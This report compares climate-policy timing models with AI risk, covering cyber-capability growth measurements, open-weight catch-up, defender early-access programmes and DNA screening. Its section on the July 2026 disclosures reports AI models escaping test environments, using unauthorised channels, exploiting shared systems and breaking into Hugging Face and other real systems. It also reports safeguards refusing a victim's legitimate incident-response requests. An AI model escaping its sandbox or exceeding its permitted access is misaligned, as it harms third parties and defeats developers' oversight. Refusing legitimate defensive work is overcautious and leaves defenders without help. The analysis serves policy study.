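In climate models, starting mitigation early makes sense because the climate responds slowly and power stations last a long time. These reasons do not apply well to AI, because a developer that withholds a model immediately prevents people from misusing it. If early restrictions on AI are justified, they must be justified for other reasons.

The benefits of emission cuts grow over decades, but withholding a dangerous AI capability has its full effect immediately and then loses it as other developers catch up. Toner compares this declining effect to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a plot of land.

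She limits this argument to capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Restricting access to the most advanced systems is more practical, because training them takes computing clusters that few organisations can afford. Export controls on chips might therefore limit how many countries can build the best models, but they cannot stop people from running older ones at home.

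The reason to restrict AI early is that capabilities soon spread, and after that nobody can delay them. By contrast, a government that starts cutting emissions late can still prevent further warming.

Mitigation and adaptation can also work together in a way they do not in the climate models, where more of one reduces the need for the other. Suppose that a capability, once widespread, brings a 10% chance of irrecoverable disaster each year until a defence is ready. The defence then works perfectly. These are the chances of getting through twenty years:

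| | No delay in the spread | Spread delayed by one year |
|---|---|---|
| No defence is ever built | 12% | 14% |
| Defence is ready after two years of exposure | 81% | 90% |

A year's delay achieves little by itself, because the danger continues for the other 19 years, but it achieves much more when a defence is on the way. This difference arises only for irrecoverable harms. If the capability instead caused a fixed amount of damage each year, a one-year delay would prevent the same amount in both rows.

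The example assumes that restrictions do not slow down work on defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they would, because restrictions concentrate expertise in a few companies and distract from protecting the systems that attackers would target. They also warn that if many applications depend on the same few models, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them. Staged release, which gives defenders access first, is a partial answer. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it so that security teams can use the newest systems to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar ones.

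Cooperation matters both for restricting AI and for defending against its harms. Like emission cuts, restrictions work less well when other countries don't adopt them, because developers there can continue. A sea wall mostly benefits the region that builds it, but many AI defences depend on what others do. For example, a terrorist can avoid a DNA company that screens its orders by using one that does not. Leaving each country to protect itself is therefore likely to work less well for AI than it does in the climate models.

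### Defences that attackers wear out

Unlike the sea, attackers look for the weakest point in a defence. Böhme and Moore report that when British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the card present, and those losses grew much faster than the banks had forecast. PINs still worked where the banks used them, but they protected against a smaller share of all fraud.

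Adversaries can also defeat a defence. A list of dangerous DNA sequences becomes less useful when someone designs a harmful sequence that is not on it. Both effects raise the wear rate in the stock equation. A successful defence may wear out faster because it gives attackers more reason to find a way around it, whereas the climate models use a constant wear rate.

Faster wear is normally a reason to build later. But threats from AI may also grow much faster than damage from the sea. The earlier sea wall cost 100, took five years to build and would have averted damage of 3 in the first year, with interest at 5%. Changing the wear rate and the growth of damage gives these starting dates:

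| | Damage grows by 4% a year | Damage doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the defence wears out each year | Start in year 36 | Should have started 2.7 years ago |
| Half of the defence wears out each year | Start in year 69 | Should have started 0.8 years ago |

Faster wear delays building the wall by 33 years when damage grows slowly, but by less than two years when damage doubles annually. When damage grows that fast, the time needed to build the wall matters more than how long it lasts. This result depends on the growth continuing. If damage doubled once and then stayed at 6 a year, neither defence would ever be worth its yearly holding cost of 15 or 55.

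AI can also help defenders replace the defences that attackers wear out. Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers could download them freely, but the tools ended up strengthening security, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the same essay, they acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the internet, attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

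The planner in the climate models can also calculate how much damage each degree of warming does. Nobody has a comparable damage function for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events and no precise model to derive them from. Without such numbers, a government cannot calculate the best starting date with a model like AD-WITCH. It can still estimate how long a defence takes to build and compare that with how quickly earlier AI capabilities spread.

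Some AI harms have no attacker. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies gradually handing important decisions to AI systems because each step seems efficient. Rules that keep people involved in such decisions would face pressure from competition and convenience even if nobody were trying to defeat them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made it clearer that resilience applies to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

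If people lost control of an AI system more capable than themselves, the system could become the adversary. Toner excludes this danger from her case for adaptation buffers. She argues that societies have often adapted when criminals and terrorists gained new tools, but have no experience of machines smarter than people, and she is much less confident that adapting to such machines would work.

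## 2026: how much warning AI harms gave, and how defenders responded

In 2026, researchers measured how quickly AI models were getting better at cyberattacks and how soon freely available models caught up with the best ones. Companies published figures on how long people took to fix the software flaws that AI models found. Together, these results allow a first comparison between the time defenders have and the time they need. There is much less evidence on biological harms.

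### How fast cyber capability grew

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on tasks such as finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI developer Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

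In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second, so the new estimate cut the expected warning by 16 months.

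Progress then outpaced even the 4.7-month estimate. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 overstates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for cyberattacks when it came out. But a defender relying on the November estimate would have expected a model this capable in about 2028. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trend, and AISI does not know whether the two models are an exception or the start of faster growth.

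AISI limits how much text a model can process in each task, which understates what the best models can do, but its simulated company networks have nobody defending them, which overstates it. AISI also has few human timings for its longest tasks, and none of the tasks takes more than 12 hours. Leaving out any single model moves the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI says it cannot tell how these skills would translate to attacks on real, defended systems.

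### How soon anyone can use it

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor or block the people who use it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The two ends of the range come from different tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June. On short tasks it did about as well as a closed model from February, and on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched a closed model from the previous November. AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it has many more of those tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be somewhat shorter.

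These months are a measurement of Toner's adaptation buffer, and they are far shorter than the couple of years she described. This is partly because she was describing models that run on a laptop, while a model anyone can download may still need much larger computers. But cost is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

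If the same gap of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that a new Chinese model was well below the best closed models. This fits the gap, since K3 came out only three months after Mythos Preview. K3 was still the strongest open-weight model so far, The Decoder reports, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

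### How long defences take

A single software fix can easily fit into this gap. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on using Mythos Preview to find flaws, reports that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, and Anthropic published it about six weeks after announcing the project, so it probably leaves out many slow cases.

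By convention, people who find a flaw give the software's makers 90 days to fix it before publishing. If the makers use all 90 days, a gap of 4 to 7 months leaves users between one and four months to install the patch. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow only 30 days for serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic reasons that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. But a shorter deadline does not by itself make anyone patch faster. In November, Anthropic was still withholding some reports of serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline. It will also negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the rules that govern internet traffic.

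Larger defences take years. GCHQ, the UK's electronic intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national defence against hacking, which may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Screening of DNA orders has taken longer. The main DNA companies adopted a common screening standard in 2009, but the US government did not make screening a condition of federal research funding until 2024. A 2025 executive order then required officials to revise or replace those rules. Most of the delay was political, since the companies already knew how to screen.

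### When to start if harm grows quickly

Under the starting rule, the earlier sea wall becomes worth having when the damage it averts rises from 3 a year to its holding cost of 15, which takes this many doublings:

ln(15 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 2.3

If damage doubles every year, work on the wall should have started about 2.7 years ago, because it takes five years to build. A defence that takes two weeks to build can wait more than two years.

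The next table applies the same rule to AISI's two doubling times. It is only an illustration, because damage may not double when task length does.

| Time to build the defence | Damage doubles every 12 months | Every 8 months | Every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Start in 27 months | Start in 18 months | Start in 10 months |
| Three months | Start in 25 months | Start in 16 months | Start in 8 months |
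| One year | Start in 16 months | Start in 7 months | 1 month late |
| Five years | 32 months late | 41 months late | 49 months late |

The growth rate matters most for defences that take about a year to build. Such a defence would be ready with seven months to spare under AISI's November estimate, but a month late under its February one. A defence that takes five years is late at any of these rates, while one that takes two weeks can wait at all of them. So a government that distrusts its growth estimates can still sort many defences solely by how long they take to build.

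### Giving defenders access first

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic argued that securing the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. This limited release is close to the staged release that Bernardi and colleagues had recommended. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

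OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI widened access in August through companies that sell security products.

Both companies have published results, and outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's:

| | Flaws found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
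| Firefox 150, tested with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 |
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Glasswing partners, April–July, plus Anthropic's own scanning to October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 |
| Anthropic's public list of open-source findings, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |
| Codex Security, a tool in Daybreak, March–June | Not given | 70,000 confirmed by people, over 500,000 judged fixed automatically |

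Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed more than ten times as many flaws as it had fixed two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. It did this while few people outside the programme could use Mythos Preview.

The partners' figures come from an Anthropic survey. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports 129,000 verified flaws from partners and 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning, with more than 33,000 of the combined total rated serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports 9,300 patches and adds that only 33 organisations supplied data. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched. The patches cover about 7% of the roughly 135,000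 flaws, but because so many partners did not report theirs, this is a minimum and cannot be used as the partners' repair rate.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability analysis, calls the number of fixes a "staggering failure". The 217 fixes are less than 1% of the findings on Anthropic's list. But Anthropic had made only a fifth of the findings public, and people can't fix flaws they don't know about. The list also probably misses some fixes, since Garrity traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. These limits do less to explain the trend. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, while the number it marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

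The difficult work now came after a flaw was found, when people had to check the finding, report it, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a study in which 94% of widely used open-source projects depended on fewer than ten developers for most of their new code.

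In the climate models' terms, early access supplied research, but defenders were short of adaptive capacity. Anthropic's initial commitments were also weighted towards research, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion, also in subsidised access. Separately, its Patch the Planet project pays security experts to check findings and help maintainers fix them. The project's first five-day effort produced dozens of completed patches.

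The security specialist Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start was as large as Anthropic suggests. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at carrying out attacks, but finding new flaws in real software is a different skill.

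Nobody has measured how many attacks early access prevented. Of the 442 flaws Garrity traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have used two. Todd reports that 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI had been exploited by mid-2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general. These figures suggest that AI-assisted discovery had not yet caused a surge in attacks through flaws defenders knew about. But they leave out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, and a successful defence would also keep the number of exploited flaws low.

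### Responses to the July disclosures

The year's best-known AI security incidents happened during tests of AI models and did not involve criminals. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared systems and reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems after a testing environment mistakenly gave them internet access.

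| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Month of the first disclosed break-in | July | April |
| Time until the company knew | About a week | About three months |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| Main changes announced | 18 August | 31 August |
| Pause in some training | Two weeks | Several weeks |

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes within about a month of disclosing the incidents. OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and introduced continuous security testing (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two-week pause (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic paused training (Nolan, 2026), moved 150 product engineers to security and planned new rules for outside testers (ITPro, *Anthropic resumes model testing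 after recent cyber incidents*). These measures take little time to set up, so the companies could have had them in place before the incidents.

OpenAI also had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had a longer delay and weaker warning. It began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress based on Anthropic's answers. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

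Barth and colleagues' proof that a defender can learn from attacks assumes that the defender sees each one. Anthropic could not learn from the April incident until July. Anthropic's review also shows how a company can learn from another company's failure before it has one of its own, if the other company discloses that failure.

Responding afterwards was workable in the Hugging Face case because the known damage was limited. According to the security firm ThreatDown, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI could investigate and change its procedures without having caused a disaster. This supports a reactive approach to failures of that size, but the same week-long delay could do far more harm if a model damaged a hospital or a power grid. Announcing new controls also does not prove that they work.

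The incidents revealed some new problems. Developers run hacking tests to get early warning of dangerous skills, but here the tests themselves caused the harm. In one Anthropic incident, the model's reasoning correctly identified its planned action as a real attack if the environment was real, but then concluded that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic has since added a test with a deliberately faulty set-up to see what a model does when it cannot succeed within the rules.

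According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, safeguards in leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model. One security executive recommends that companies keep a vetted model ready on their own computers for such emergencies. Anthropic's expanded access programme, announced in October, covers incident response, but organisations have to apply and may wait a few days for an answer, so a company that applies only after an attack starts could lose those days.

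A quicker response can sometimes prevent the loss. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. The bank needed the model and staff in place when the fraud happened, though it did not need to foresee that particular fraud.

### What a biology trial could measure

In biology, the most direct evidence comes from people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

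About 5% of the group with AI completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore provides no clear evidence that AI helped novices, but a substantial benefit remains possible.

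The study also tested mid-2025 models, in laboratory work that summer, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared. The result is a reason not to assume that the tested models turned novices into capable virologists. It doesn't show what 2026 models can do, or how much they would help someone with training.

Slow measurement uses up warning time. The trial took about eight months from the start of laboratory work to publication, longer than the gap AISI found between closed and open-weight models in cyber. If the gap in biology is similar, a trial that began when a dangerous capability first appeared might be published only after anyone could download a model that has it. A government that waited for such a result before expanding DNA screening would only then begin a reform that has already taken the US more than fifteen years.
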